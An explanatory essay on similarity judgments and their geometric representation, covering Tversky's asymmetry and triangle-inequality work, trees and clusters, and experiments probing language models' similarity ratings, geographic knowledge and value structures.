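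Analysts can also draw the asymmetry on the map. The program described in RDocumentation's *driftVectors* makes a flat map of the averages and adds an arrow to each item showing the size and direction of its asymmetries. Mair's examples there include the Morse signals.

The slide-vector model, which CRAN's guide also covers, uses one arrow for the whole map, like a steady wind that makes a flight longer in one direction than the other. On a line with Luxembourg at 0, France at 5 and a wind of 1, the distance is 4 from Luxembourg to France and 6 from France to Luxembourg. Unlike a model with a free bias for every item, this one predicts a new item's asymmetries from its position on the map. *Local asymmetry in spatial interactions* (2025) develops a more general version and splits the misfit into symmetric and asymmetric parts, which shows whether a map's errors are mainly in distances or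 in directions.

### Data that would separate the explanations

In explanations based on salience, density or bias, each item has a number, and the asymmetry between two items depends on the difference between their numbers. So if A is more like B than B is like A, and B is more like C than C is like B, then A must be more like C than C is like A. Asymmetries that run in a circle would count against all three explanations, but finding none would not help us choose between them.

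We can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time, which is easier with a language model than with people because we can invent the items. For example, we can describe two imaginary countries in the prompt, with five facts true of both, two true only of the small country and six true only of the large one. If every fact counts equally, the contrast model in the example predicts a difference of 2.4 between the two directions of comparison. Adding four more facts about only the large country should double the difference to 4.8. A density effect should appear when we leave both descriptions unchanged and add several other countries that resemble one of the two.

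We could test for an effect of familiarity by mentioning one country more often without adding any facts about it. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* reports a comparable experiment with people. They rated the similarity of colour patches, did an unrelated task in which some colours appeared ten times as often as others, and then rated the patches again. Their second ratings were significantly more asymmetric than their first.

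Seeing a colour more often gives it no new features, so the result seems to favour a bias attached to the whole item. But the contrast model can also explain the result, because Tversky included frequency and familiarity among the things that make an item salient. This makes the model hard to refute unless researchers measure salience separately.

The averages also help distinguish a map with biases from the contrast model, because only the map requires them to behave like distances, for example by obeying the triangle inequality.

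### The country experiment with language models

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated Tversky and Gati's experiment with eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and five versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They asked the models to rate the similarity of all 21 pairs of countries, in both orders, on a scale from 0 to 20. One wording asked the model to "assess the degree to which" one country is similar to the other, another asked whether it is similar, and a third asked how similar the two countries are. The eight models, three wordings and four levels of randomness in the replies made 96 combinations.

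The researchers also put both orders into a single prompt. They expected people to give the same rating twice when they see both questions together, and wanted the models to do the same. A combination therefore had to produce significantly higher ratings when the less prominent country came first in separate prompts, and no significant difference between the two orders in the joint prompt.

According to the text, nine combinations met both criteria, but the table lists eight. Either number is weak evidence of asymmetry. In 96 one-sided tests at the 5% level, about five would succeed by chance if order never mattered. If the tests were independent, eight or more would succeed about 11% of the time, and nine or more about 5% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because many involve the same model, so a cluster of chance successes is more likely. The smallest *p*-value in the table is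 0.017, and 96 independent tests would produce one at least that small by chance about 80% of the time.

The pattern of successes also departs from what Tversky's theory predicts. Three of the eight combinations in the table used the question "how similar are" the two countries, which has no direction and should produce no asymmetry. No model succeeded with more than one wording. GPT-4 succeeded with the wording closest to the original, but at only one of the four levels of randomness. Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models largely show no significant asymmetry.

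Their second criterion also conflicts with the human evidence. Aguilar and Medin found asymmetry only when people answered both questions in a row, so a model that behaved like those people would have failed the test.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. People's ratings differed by only 0.42 points on average, and a model that answers in whole numbers will often give the same rating in both orders even if it judges the similarity to be slightly higher in one of them. Averages weighted by token probabilities would be more sensitive. New pairs of countries would also be better, since the models may have been trained on discussions of Tversky's work that mention North Korea and China.

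Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with newer models, but order can still affect them on other tasks. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models chose between moral principles in trade-offs grouped into 30 sets. Reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles, or the inconsistencies in it, in 26 of the sets. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), models rated hateful comments, and the order of the questions had a significant effect only on the four weakest models. Neither result shows whether any of these models has asymmetric similarities.

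### Separating asymmetry from position bias

The order of the items can affect a model's ratings even if everything it has learned about them is symmetric. Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state for the second country can reflect the first country, but not the reverse.

Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the difference between the two orders, but a bias that differs between items can look exactly like the asymmetry that Tversky described. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports such biases in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models made judgments about people in various professions, with either the man or the woman first, and the effect of order varied greatly between professions. People in an earlier study showed no significant effect of order.

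The bias can also change direction with the format of the question. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points in one format and towards the last option by 23.3 points in another, so no fixed correction would remove it.

In "How similar is Luxembourg to France?", Luxembourg is both the subject and the first country named. To separate the effects of these two roles, we also need questions that name the referent first. The table shows how a model would answer if only the subject mattered and if only the country named first mattered.

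| Question | Only the subject matters | Only the first name matters |
|---|---|---|
| How similar is Luxembourg to France? | 9 | 9 |
| How similar is France to Luxembourg? | 5 | 5 |
| With France as the standard, how similar is Luxembourg to it? | 9 | 5 |
| With Luxembourg as the standard, how similar is France to it? | 5 | 9 |

We can't distinguish these cases with only the first two questions, which resemble the ones Uprety and colleagues asked, but with all four we can measure both effects. Suppose the answers are 9, 5, 8 and 6. The average is 8.5 when Luxembourg is the subject and 5.5 when France is, so the role in the comparison makes a difference of 3. The average is 7.5 when Luxembourg comes first and 6.5 when France does, so position makes a difference of 1. Calling a country "the standard" may make it more prominent, so we should try several wordings.

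A question without a direction is a useful control. If the answer to "How similar are Luxembourg and France to each other?" changes when we swap the names, the cause must be the order of the names.

We can also ask about difference instead of similarity. Tversky and Gati had two groups of 23 students rate how different the countries in each pair were, and the ratings were 0.63 points higher when the more prominent country came first. The contrast model predicts this reversal. A language model that simply gives higher numbers whenever the less prominent country comes first would show the opposite pattern in its difference ratings.

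Before asking any of these questions, we should measure prominence separately, for example by asking which country in each pair is better known. We can then test whether the role effect goes in the predicted direction across many pairs. This helps us avoid explaining each asymmetry only after seeing it. It would not rule out a position bias that depends on prominence, so we still need all four questions.

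Even an asymmetry that passes these tests won't appear in a table of hidden-state similarities. As Chen and colleagues point out, cosine similarity is the same in both directions, and so is straight-line distance. We could instead look for the single-item scores in the hidden states. We would calculate a score for each of 100 countries from the model's answers, then train a probe to predict the scores from hidden states that the model computed for each country on its own. If the probe also worked for countries it wasn't trained on, the scores would reflect something the model represents about the countries themselves, though perhaps only how often their names appear in text. To find out whether the model uses that information when it compares countries, we would have to change the information in the hidden states and see whether the asymmetry changes.

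## What other kinds of similarity does a map misrepresent?

Jamaica is like Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was like Soviet Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica was not like Russia at all. Tversky adapted this example from William James to question whether similarity follows another rule of distances, the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If a map shows Cuba close to both Jamaica and Russia, it must also show Jamaica and Russia fairly close to each other.

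### Why ratings alone can't break the rule

Suppose a respondent's dissimilarities are 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia. These numbers can't be distances, because going from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba would total 5, which is less than the direct distance of 9. But a rating scale has no natural zero, so we can add the same amount to every number. Adding 4 gives 6, 7 and 13, and the three countries now fit on a line with Cuba in the middle. A large enough constant removes this kind of inconsistency from any table. It also leaves the rank order unchanged, so nonmetric scaling can make this correction without increasing stress. But the map no longer shows how close Cuba is to both of the other countries.

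To test the inequality, we need an assumption about how similarity depends on distance. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used Shepard's law that similarity falls exponentially with distance, *S* = e^(−*d*). Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

*S*(A, C) ≥ *S*(A, B) × *S*(B, C).

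We can check this rule on a table of ratings. If the scale runs from 1 to 9, we subtract 1 from each rating and divide by 8, so that similarities run from 0 to 1. Ratings of 7 for A and B, 6 for B and C, and 3 for A and C become 0.75, 0.625 and 0.25. These ratings break the rule because the product of the first two similarities is about 0.47, which is more than 0.25.

Yearsley and colleagues had 431 people online rate the pairs in 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other things. They chose triplets in which A and C seemed likely to be the least similar pair. A quarter of all possible combinations of three ratings break the rule, so they used 25% as the chance rate.

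| A, B and C | People whose ratings broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Razor, knife, fork | 59.4% |
| Feather, fur, bear | 54.3% |
| India, Pakistan, Iran | 49.7% |
| Jamaica, Cuba, Russia | 41.4% |
| Spain, France, Switzerland | 27.2% |
| Norway, Latvia, Slovenia | 12.6% |

The rate was significantly above 25% for four triplets of countries and ten of the others. When the researchers left out ratings of 1, which make a violation impossible, the overall result for countries was no longer significant.

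Even 41.4% is not much evidence against the inequality. If someone's true similarities lie exactly on the limit, random errors will make the ratings violate the inequality about half the time. Only the ratings for razor, knife and fork violate it clearly more often than that. The result also depends on the exponential law. If similarity falls exponentially with the square of distance instead, as *S* = e^(−*d*²), the ratings of 7, 6 and 3 obey the triangle inequality, because the lower limit on the similarity of A and C drops from 0.47 to 0.22.

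In 1982 Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, found a way to avoid choosing a formula. For example, four house plants might differ in height and pot width. Plant *a* is short in a narrow pot, *b* is tall in a narrow pot, *c* is tall in a wide pot, and *m* is medium in both respects. If people find both *a* and *c* more like *b* than like *m*, then the route from *a* to *c* is shorter through *b* than through *m*. Tversky and Gati also assume that distances along a straight line add up, which is called segmental additivity. If *m* lies on the line from *a* to *c*, the route through *m* is then the direct one, and the detour through *b* would have to be shorter, which is impossible.

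People might well judge the plants like this because *a* and *b* have identical pots, while *a* and *m* have nothing in common. Tversky and Gati called this the coincidence hypothesis. It held in their experiments with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, whose attributes people can easily attend to separately. The usual distance rules can't produce this pattern. If the steps in height and width are equal, *b* and *m* are equally far from *a* under the city-block rule, and *m* is closer under the Euclidean rule. Giving up segmental additivity could save the triangle inequality, but it would also mean giving up these familiar maps.

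The plant test needs only two comparisons, so it suits a language model whose ratings we don't trust as measurements. We can describe the plants in words, vary the attributes, and count how often the model chooses *b* over *m* in both comparisons.

### One map for several comparisons

The Cuban example probably works because people compare different pairs of countries in different respects. Suppose someone rates how dissimilar Jamaica, Cuba and Russia are. For geography, they give 1 to Jamaica and Cuba and 9 to each of the other two pairs. For politics, they give 1 to Cuba and Russia and 9 to each of the others. Each set of ratings obeys the triangle inequality. But if the person judges each pair by the respect in which the two countries are most alike, the ratings are 1, 1 and 9, which violate the inequality because 9 is more than 1 + 1. If the person averages the two respects instead, the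 ratings are 5, 5 and 9. These fit on a map, but the map misrepresents both the geography and the politics.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means nothing until we say in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner replied in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that the process of comparing two things helps determine which respects matter. In one of their experiments, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a shape that had three or four prongs depending on whether a bump at the side counted. Students tended to describe this shape as having three prongs when it was next to a drawing with three clear prongs, and four when it was next to a drawing with four. On average, 15.75 descriptions per set of drawings fitted the drawing alongside, and 4.86 fitted the alternative.

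An item has no fixed place on a map if its features depend on what we compare it with. This can happen with familiar words such as "grey". People judge grey hair to be more like white hair than black hair, but grey clouds to be more like black clouds than white ones.

How similar two items seem can also depend on the other items in the set. Tversky asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, with only one of the three differing between the groups.

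| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky argues that people give more weight to features that divide the set into groups. When the set includes Poland, they give more weight to whether a country is communist, so they group Austria with Sweden. But when it includes Norway, they give more weight to geography, so they group Austria with Hungary.

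Cheng (1990), in *Context-Dependent Similarity*, shows with a small calculation how this could work. Each country either has or lacks four attributes: northern, central, communist and neutral. If a proportion *p* of the four countries in a set has an attribute, a difference in that attribute counts

−log₂(1 − 2*p* + 2*p*²).

This is 1 when the attribute splits the set in half and 0.68 when it separates one country from the rest. Austria differs from Sweden in being central rather than northern, and from Hungary in being neutral rather than communist. When the set includes Poland, only Sweden is northern, so Austria is 1.68 from Sweden and 2 from Hungary. When Norway replaces Poland, only Hungary is communist, so Austria is 2 from Sweden and 1.68 from Hungary. Cheng picked the attributes to suit the example, so the calculation illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it.

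Much of the change in people's choices has a simpler explanation. Norway takes votes from Sweden among people who want to pick a Nordic country, just as Poland takes votes from Hungary. The combined Nordic share fell only from 49% to 40%. Austria is also an extreme case. Across 20 such sets, changing one option shifted the other choices by an average of 9 percentage points. When Tversky and Gati had people rank the options in a similar experiment, the shifts for Austria were only 3 points for Sweden and 15 for Hungary.

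Ratings of single pairs avoid the problem of competing options. Tversky and Gati had people rate pairs of neighbouring countries, in a list from one continent or in a list that mixed Europe and the Americas. The mixed lists raised the average rating by 0.57 points on a 20-point scale, presumably because being European or American distinguished some pairs from others. The effect was barely significant, and the rating fell for five of the 16 pairs, including Sweden and Norway. Tversky and Gati called such effects relatively small and thought maps could still be useful approximations, just as a surveyor can treat a small area of the earth as flat.

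A language model's comparison set depends on how we question it. If we ask about each pair in a new conversation, the model sees only those two items, whereas people usually remember the earlier pairs. In an odd-one-out question, the third item supplies a context, so a map fitted to millions of triplets averages over many contexts. To measure how much this matters, we can ask about the same pairs alone, after a list of similar items, and after a list of varied items, then make a map from each set of answers. Asking separately about geography, politics and overall similarity would show whether the general map combines two simpler ones.

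### Items that are close to everything

Suppose we ask how alike 20 fruits are and include the word "fruit" as a 21st item. Each of the 20 may be more like "fruit" than like any other item on the list. "Fruit" would then be the nearest neighbour of all 20, but no point on a flat map can be the nearest neighbour of that many others.

On a two-dimensional map, at most six items can have the same nearest neighbour, or five if there are no ties. Suppose an item H is the nearest neighbour of both P and Q. Then P and Q are at least as far from each other as either is from H, so PQ is the longest side of the triangle PQH. The angle at H is therefore at least 60 degrees, and only six such angles fit around a point. *Maximizing the Maximum Degree* (2024) explains that, in general, the limit is the kissing number of the space, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of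 the same size without overlapping. It is 2 on a line, 6 in a plane and 12 in three dimensions, however many items the map contains.

In 1986 Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson looked for such hubs in 100 tables of similarity data. Most tables of perceptual data, such as colours and sounds, stayed within the range expected for points scattered in a space of few dimensions. Many tables of conceptual data exceeded it, most strikingly when they included a category's name along with its members.

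Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, explore a measure called centrality as a check on scaling. We count how many times each item is another item's nearest neighbour, square the counts, and average them. If "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of all 20 other items in a set, centrality is (20² + 1²)/21, or 19.1. On a flat map of 21 items without ties, it can't exceed 4.8, and for many points scattered at random in a plane it is about 1.6. We should calculate centrality from the judgments before scaling, then from the map. If it is much lower on the map, the map has hidden the fact that one item is the nearest neighbour of many others.

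Whole-number ratings make this check unreliable because many items will have several nearest neighbours. A model might also create a false hub by giving high ratings to any pair that includes a particular word, so we should check whether the hub also appears with a different question format. If the hub is a category name, we can leave it out of the scaling and draw a line around its members on the map instead.

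### Trees and overlapping clusters

Categories can distort a map even when their names aren't on it. Suppose a respondent judges each of three mammals to be equally unlike each of three fish. On a flat map, at most one point is equally far from three different points, so the three mammals would have to share one point. Keeping all six animals apart takes four dimensions. With fewer, the program has to distort the judgments or collapse a group into a point, producing the degenerate maps described earlier.

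A tree can represent these judgments easily. The animals are at the ends of the branches, and the dissimilarity of two animals depends on how far up the tree their branches join. Every mammal's branch joins every fish's branch at the same place, so all the dissimilarities between a mammal and a fish are equal. *Extended similarity trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) gives the rule for the simplest trees: among any three items, the two larger distances are equal. For a cat, a dog and a trout, the distances might be 2, 6 and 6. Additive trees relax this rule by measuring distance as the length of the path along the branches and letting branches differ in length, so an unusual mammal can be further from everything else.

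We can use the rule about three items as a quick check by going through all the triples in the table and seeing whether the middle dissimilarity is usually closer to the largest than to the smallest. Points in a plane sometimes produce this pattern too, so we should compare the result with simulated flat maps that have the same number of items and similar noise.

Trees have their own limitation, because two groups in a tree must either be separate or lie one inside the other. Judgments of the digits from 0 to 9 don't fit this pattern. Shepard and Phipps Arabie analysed them using clusters that may overlap, each with its own weight. Tversky reprints the nine clusters, which include these five:

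| Digits | Weight | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 0.305 | Powers of two |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.288 | Large numbers |
| 3, 6, 9 | 0.279 | Multiples of three |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.202 | Odd numbers |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.146 | Smallish numbers |

The more clusters two digits share, and the larger those clusters' weights, the more alike the digits are. The digits 3 and 9 are both odd and both multiples of three, which gives 0.279 + 0.202 = 0.481. The digits 3 and 4 share only the last cluster, which gives 0.146. A line from 0 to 9 would put 3 next to 4, although 3 is more like 9. A tree couldn't place 6 in one group with 3 and 9 and in another with 7, 8 and 9. Corter and Tversky's extended trees keep the branches but allow some clusters to cut across them.

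A fair comparison between these models has to account for their flexibility. A flat map of 30 items has 60 coordinates, but shifting and rotating the map accounts for three of them, which leaves 57 that affect the distances. An additive tree of 30 items has up to 57 branches, so the two are well matched, although the program also chooses the tree's shape. The simplest kind of tree has only 29 adjustable heights. The flexibility of overlapping clusters is harder to count, because the program fits nine weights but also selects the nine clusters from 1,013 possible groups of two or more digits.

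The safest way to choose between models is to use cross-validation and see which one best predicts the order of the omitted pairs. All the models should have the same freedom to stretch the rating scale, because a nonmetric map will usually fit better than a metric tree even if the items really form a tree. For a mixed set of animals, tools and colours, we might use a tree for the categories and a separate map for the colours.

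### Tests on word vectors

Researchers have tested some of these objections on word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. *Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) compares the words people produce in free association with Latent Semantic Analysis, which computes vectors from how often words appear in different documents. "Asteroid" is strongly associated with "belt", and "belt" with "buckle", but "asteroid" has little to do with "buckle". The vectors could not account for such violations of the triangle inequality.

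Griffiths and colleagues proposed a topic model instead, in which each topic gives every word a probability. The probability that one word brings another to mind is

*P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) = Σ *P*(*w*₂ | topic) × *P*(topic | *w*₁),

where the sum runs over all topics. Suppose "asteroid" belongs only to astronomy, "buckle" only to clothing, and "belt" equally to both. If "belt" has a probability of 0.1 within astronomy and "buckle" has 0.1 within clothing, "asteroid" leads to "belt" with a probability of 0.1 and "belt" leads to "buckle" with 0.05. But "asteroid" never leads to "buckle". The two meanings of "belt" stay separate, whereas a single point would have to lie somewhere between them.

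A decade later, in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) reached a similar conclusion about Word2Vec and GloVe, two popular systems that learn vectors from much larger collections of text. These also failed to reproduce some patterns in human word associations, because distances obey rules that those patterns break. A much simpler method, counting how often words appear near each other, did well enough to give the paper its subtitle, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Counting Words Near Other Words*.

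Both tests used associations, not similarity judgments. Chen and colleagues instead asked 60 people to rate how good analogies between pairs of words were, from 1 to 7. They made 12 sets of three pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". A mother cares for a baby as a nurse cares for a patient, and a baby can grow into a mother as a tadpole grows into a frog, but a patient does not grow into a nurse. The average rating was 5.44 for the first and second pairs, 5.43 for the second and third, and 2.99 for the first and third. Similarities calculated from Word2Vec and GloVe did not differ significantly between the three comparisons.

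Chen and colleagues conclude that people's ratings violated the triangle inequality, but this depends on which number we subtract the ratings from to get dissimilarities. If we subtract them from 7, the dissimilarities are 1.56, 1.57 and 4.01, which violate the inequality because the first two add up to less than the third. If we subtract them from 8, they are 2.56, 2.57 and 5.01, and the inequality holds. The experiment is stronger evidence that the vectors missed a distinction that people found obvious.

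Vectors can sometimes represent the Cuban pattern. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, and angles obey the triangle inequality. If A and B have a cosine of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a cosine of at least 0.62. But if the first two cosines are 0.7, the third can be zero, because the first two angles are about 46 degrees each and together can make a right angle. The geometry therefore rules out the pattern only when the first two similarities are very high. Cosines of 0.7, 0.7 and zero would even fail Yearsley and colleagues' test, because 0.7 × 0.7 is more than zero, although every word has a fixed place in an ordinary space.

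### What more dimensions and context can fix

The hidden states of a language model avoid several of these problems because they have thousands of dimensions. The kissing number, which limits hubs, rises from 240 in eight dimensions to 196,560 in 24. A high-dimensional space also has room for trees and for items that are equally far apart.

Hidden states also depend on the surrounding text, so "Cuba" can be close to "Jamaica" in a sentence about islands and close to "Russia" in a sentence about the Cold War. Each set of hidden states obeys the rules for distances, but the model's answers can break them because they come from different sets. The old objections to word vectors therefore don't show that a language model can't judge similarity as people do.

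However, this flexibility makes the model much harder to interpret. We can't look at a map with thousands of dimensions, and with enough dimensions any rank order fits, so a good fit isn't evidence that the map is right. Giving each item a new position for every comparison is worse. If we compare each of 50 countries with the other 49, we get 2,450 positions instead of 50. Every pair can then have whatever distance it needs, so we can't use one judgment to predict another.

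Weighted scaling is a compromise. All contexts share one map, but each context *k* has its own weight *w* for each dimension:

*d*ᵢⱼ = √[*w*ₖ₁(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + *w*ₖ₂(*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)²].

If the first dimension is geography and the second is politics, the first should get nearly all the weight in questions about islands, and the second in questions about the Cold War. With 50 countries and ten contexts, the method fits 100 coordinates and 20 weights, whereas ten separate flat maps would need 1,000 coordinates. We could test the method by estimating the two weights for a new context from the model's judgments of ten countries, then predicting its judgments of the other 40. If the predictions are poor, the contexts differ in more than the weight they give to two shared dimensions, and we would need more dimensions or separate maps.

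## Can a similarity map show what a model believes about the world?

The distances between cities are known, so we can compare a map made from a language model's statements about cities with a real map. A city in the wrong place may reveal something false that the model believes. But we can't mark a model right or wrong for rating violet as more like blue than like yellow, because there is no official table of similarities.

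Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, tried this with Meta's LLaMA-13B. They chose 93 cities in the contiguous United States and had the model complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is". They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the answers into a flat map. To test one city, they used Procrustes alignment to fit the other 92 points to their true latitudes and longitudes, applied the same transformation to the remaining point, and measured how far it landed from the real city.

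They repeated the procedure with dissimilarities from other sources. One was how often the model named a city after prompts such as "Albany, New York is near". Another was how often two cities appeared in the same sentence in a large collection of web text.

| Source of the dissimilarities | Average error, whole country | Average error within one region |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km | 57 km |
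| Distances stated by the model | 347 km | 177 km |
| Cities named after "near" | 751 km | 329 km |
| Appearances in the same sentence | 1,237 km | 426 km |
| Cities named after "and" | 1,360 km | 454 km |
| Random guesses | 1,440 km | 483 km |

The stated distances correlated 0.92 with the true ones. Part of the remaining error comes from the method, which gives an average error of 190 km even when run on the true distances. The method treats latitude and longitude as coordinates on a flat sheet, but a degree of longitude spans about 97 km at the latitude of Houston and only 73 km at the Canadian border. No single rotation and scale can therefore fit the whole country.

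The scaling program also started the 92 known cities at their true positions, so it may have settled into a local minimum near them. This can't explain the whole result, because the sentence counts were given the same starting positions and did little better than random guesses. Still, random starting positions would have made a cleaner test.

Nobody seems to have repeated the scaling experiment with a newer model, but later work has asked models for positions directly. In 2026, Decoupes and Guille's *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* tested 29 models on the coordinates of the 1,000 largest towns in France. The most accurate, Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 km on average. *how does a blind model see the earth* draws a map without similarity judgments or scaling, by giving a model evenly spaced coordinates from all over the globe and having it reply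 "Land" or "Water" to each. The resulting picture of the continents is imperfect but recognisable.

### When a misplaced city is a false belief

Suppose a model outputs distances of 390 km between Paris and Lyon, 165 km between Paris and Brest, and 295 km between Lyon and Brest. Scaling turns these distances into a triangle, which we can rotate or flip. So far, no point on the map is in the wrong place, because the points have city names but aren't yet tied to locations on Earth.

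Now we put Paris and Lyon at their true positions. The true distance between them is about 390 km, so the scale is right, and Brest can be at only two points, one on each side of the line from Paris to Lyon. One is near Troyes, east of Paris, and the other is south of Orléans. Both are inland, but the real Brest is an Atlantic port about 505 km west of Paris. We could use a third known city to find out which point the model's distances imply, but both are wrong. We can now check what the map implies by asking the model other questions, such as whether Brest is closer to Paris than Lyon is, and whether Brest is on the coast.

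A misplaced point need not reflect a false belief. Decoupes and Guille found that some Mistral and Llama models left the minus sign off longitudes, which mirrored towns in Brittany to the east of the Greenwich meridian. Brest lies at 4.5 degrees west, so without the minus sign it lands near Troyes. If the model's other answers describe Brest as an Atlantic port 500 km from Paris, it probably has the right location stored and is making a notation error. If they describe Brest as inland and a short drive from Paris, the error looks much more like a belief.

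Sunset times offer a less direct test. The sun sets about four minutes later for every degree of longitude west, so around the equinox it sets in Brest about 27 minutes after it sets in Paris. If Brest were near Troyes, the sun would set there about 9 minutes before it set in Paris. A model that gets the sunset right but the longitude wrong is using better information than its stated coordinates suggest.

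### Reading places and dates from hidden states

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map in the hidden states of Meta's Llama 2 models. They gave the models nearly 40,000 names of places around the world and recorded the hidden state at the end of each name. They fitted linear probes, which predict latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, and tested them on names they hadn't used for fitting. With the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in location worldwide, 86% within the United States and 36% within New York City. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out.

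The spelling of a name already gives away a good deal, however. Places ending in "-ville" and places ending in "-grad" tend to lie in different parts of the world. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same locations from short strings of letters in the names, without any language model. Spelling alone explained 61% of the variation worldwide, 46% in the United States and 33% in New York. For the world, the probe therefore recovered

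(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 77%

of what spelling left unexplained. The New York result was within the margin of error of the spelling result, so it is no evidence that Llama 2 has a map of the city.

A second worry is that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. A hidden state could record that a place is in France or Japan without recording where either country is. The probe could then learn to add 47 degrees of latitude for France and 36 for Japan. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then used it to locate places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted location was. Leaving out the country raised this error from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random predictions. The probes tended to put a missing country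 in the right direction but not at the right distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark regard as only weak evidence that the model represents a place's position as well as its country.

They also tested whether the model uses the information the probes read. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a single unit whose activity tracked the release dates of artworks. They gave the model unfinished sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and set the unit to different values, which changed the decade the model predicted.

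*There is a globe in your LLM* extends the approach by training probes to predict positions in three dimensions. A globe represents distances better than the usual flat world map, which puts Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges even though they are close together.

A similarity map of hidden states may not look like an atlas, even if probes can recover location from them. A probe picks out the few directions that carry location, while ordinary distances depend on every direction. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the hidden states varied most along directions that separated kinds of places, such as cities and natural landmarks. A flat map of these hidden states would probably separate places mainly by kind, and might not show geography at all.

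### A map of human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as self-direction and stimulation (the wish for novelty), tend to be important to the same people, while opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend not to be. Values, unlike cities, have no true positions to look up, so the best available reference is a survey of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Scaling applied to their answers places the values roughly in Schwartz's circle.

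Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models the same questionnaire. It has 57 short descriptions of people, which the respondent rates from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Each model completed it 300 times under each of several instructions. The researchers scored 19 values in each run, correlated every pair of values across the runs, used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a two-dimensional map, and aligned that map with the human one. The table shows the sum of squared differences between the two maps, with the randomness of the replies set to zero.

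| Model | Plain questionnaire | Answer as a named person | Answer as a person with a given value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

If we first scale both maps to the same size, as is usual, GPT-4's plain map accounts for only 8% of the variation in the human map, about what we would expect from two unrelated maps. When the researchers told the models to answer as someone who cares about something such as "obeying all rules and laws", all six produced the circle seen in the human map.

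The first result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 understands values. Measuring a correlation across runs requires answers that differ between runs, and a model's answers hardly vary when it completes the same questionnaire 300 times without randomness. The circle in the human data comes from differences between people, so it doesn't describe what any one person thinks either.

The second result follows from how the models played their parts. Rozen and colleagues found that a model told to hold one value gave the highest score to that value, slightly lower scores to its neighbours on the circle, and the lowest to values on the opposite side. The scores roughly followed a sine wave. Suppose the score of a value at angle *v* is exactly cos(*v* − *a*) when the assigned value is at angle *a*. If the assigned values are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between the scores of two values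 at *v* and *w* is

cos(*v* − *w*).

Values 45 degrees apart then correlate at 0.71 and opposite values at −1, and scaling these correlations reproduces the circle. So the models have learned which values tend to go together in people. This is a belief about the world, and the survey confirms it, but it doesn't show which values a model itself favours. Rozen and colleagues conclude from the plain questionnaire that models can't be treated as "individuals" with coherent priorities.

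*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports that in moral dilemmas, models such as GPT-4o preferred tradition to conformity 70% of the time and conformity to stimulation 80%. If each value had a fixed strength, the odds would multiply and the models would have preferred tradition to stimulation about 90% of the time, but they chose each about equally often. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, the values models express in questionnaires frequently differ from those they show in open-ended conversation. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) proposes having people and models sort the same statements by priority, which forces both to trade values off against each other and makes their value structures easier to compare.

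### Can structure alone represent anything?

In their 1970 paper, Shepard and Chipman had people compare the shapes of 15 US states, sometimes from outlines and sometimes from names alone. The two sets of judgments agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman proposed a second-order isomorphism, in which the relations among representations match the relations among the things represented. The representation of Colorado need not resemble Colorado, as long as it is close to the representations of states with similar shapes.

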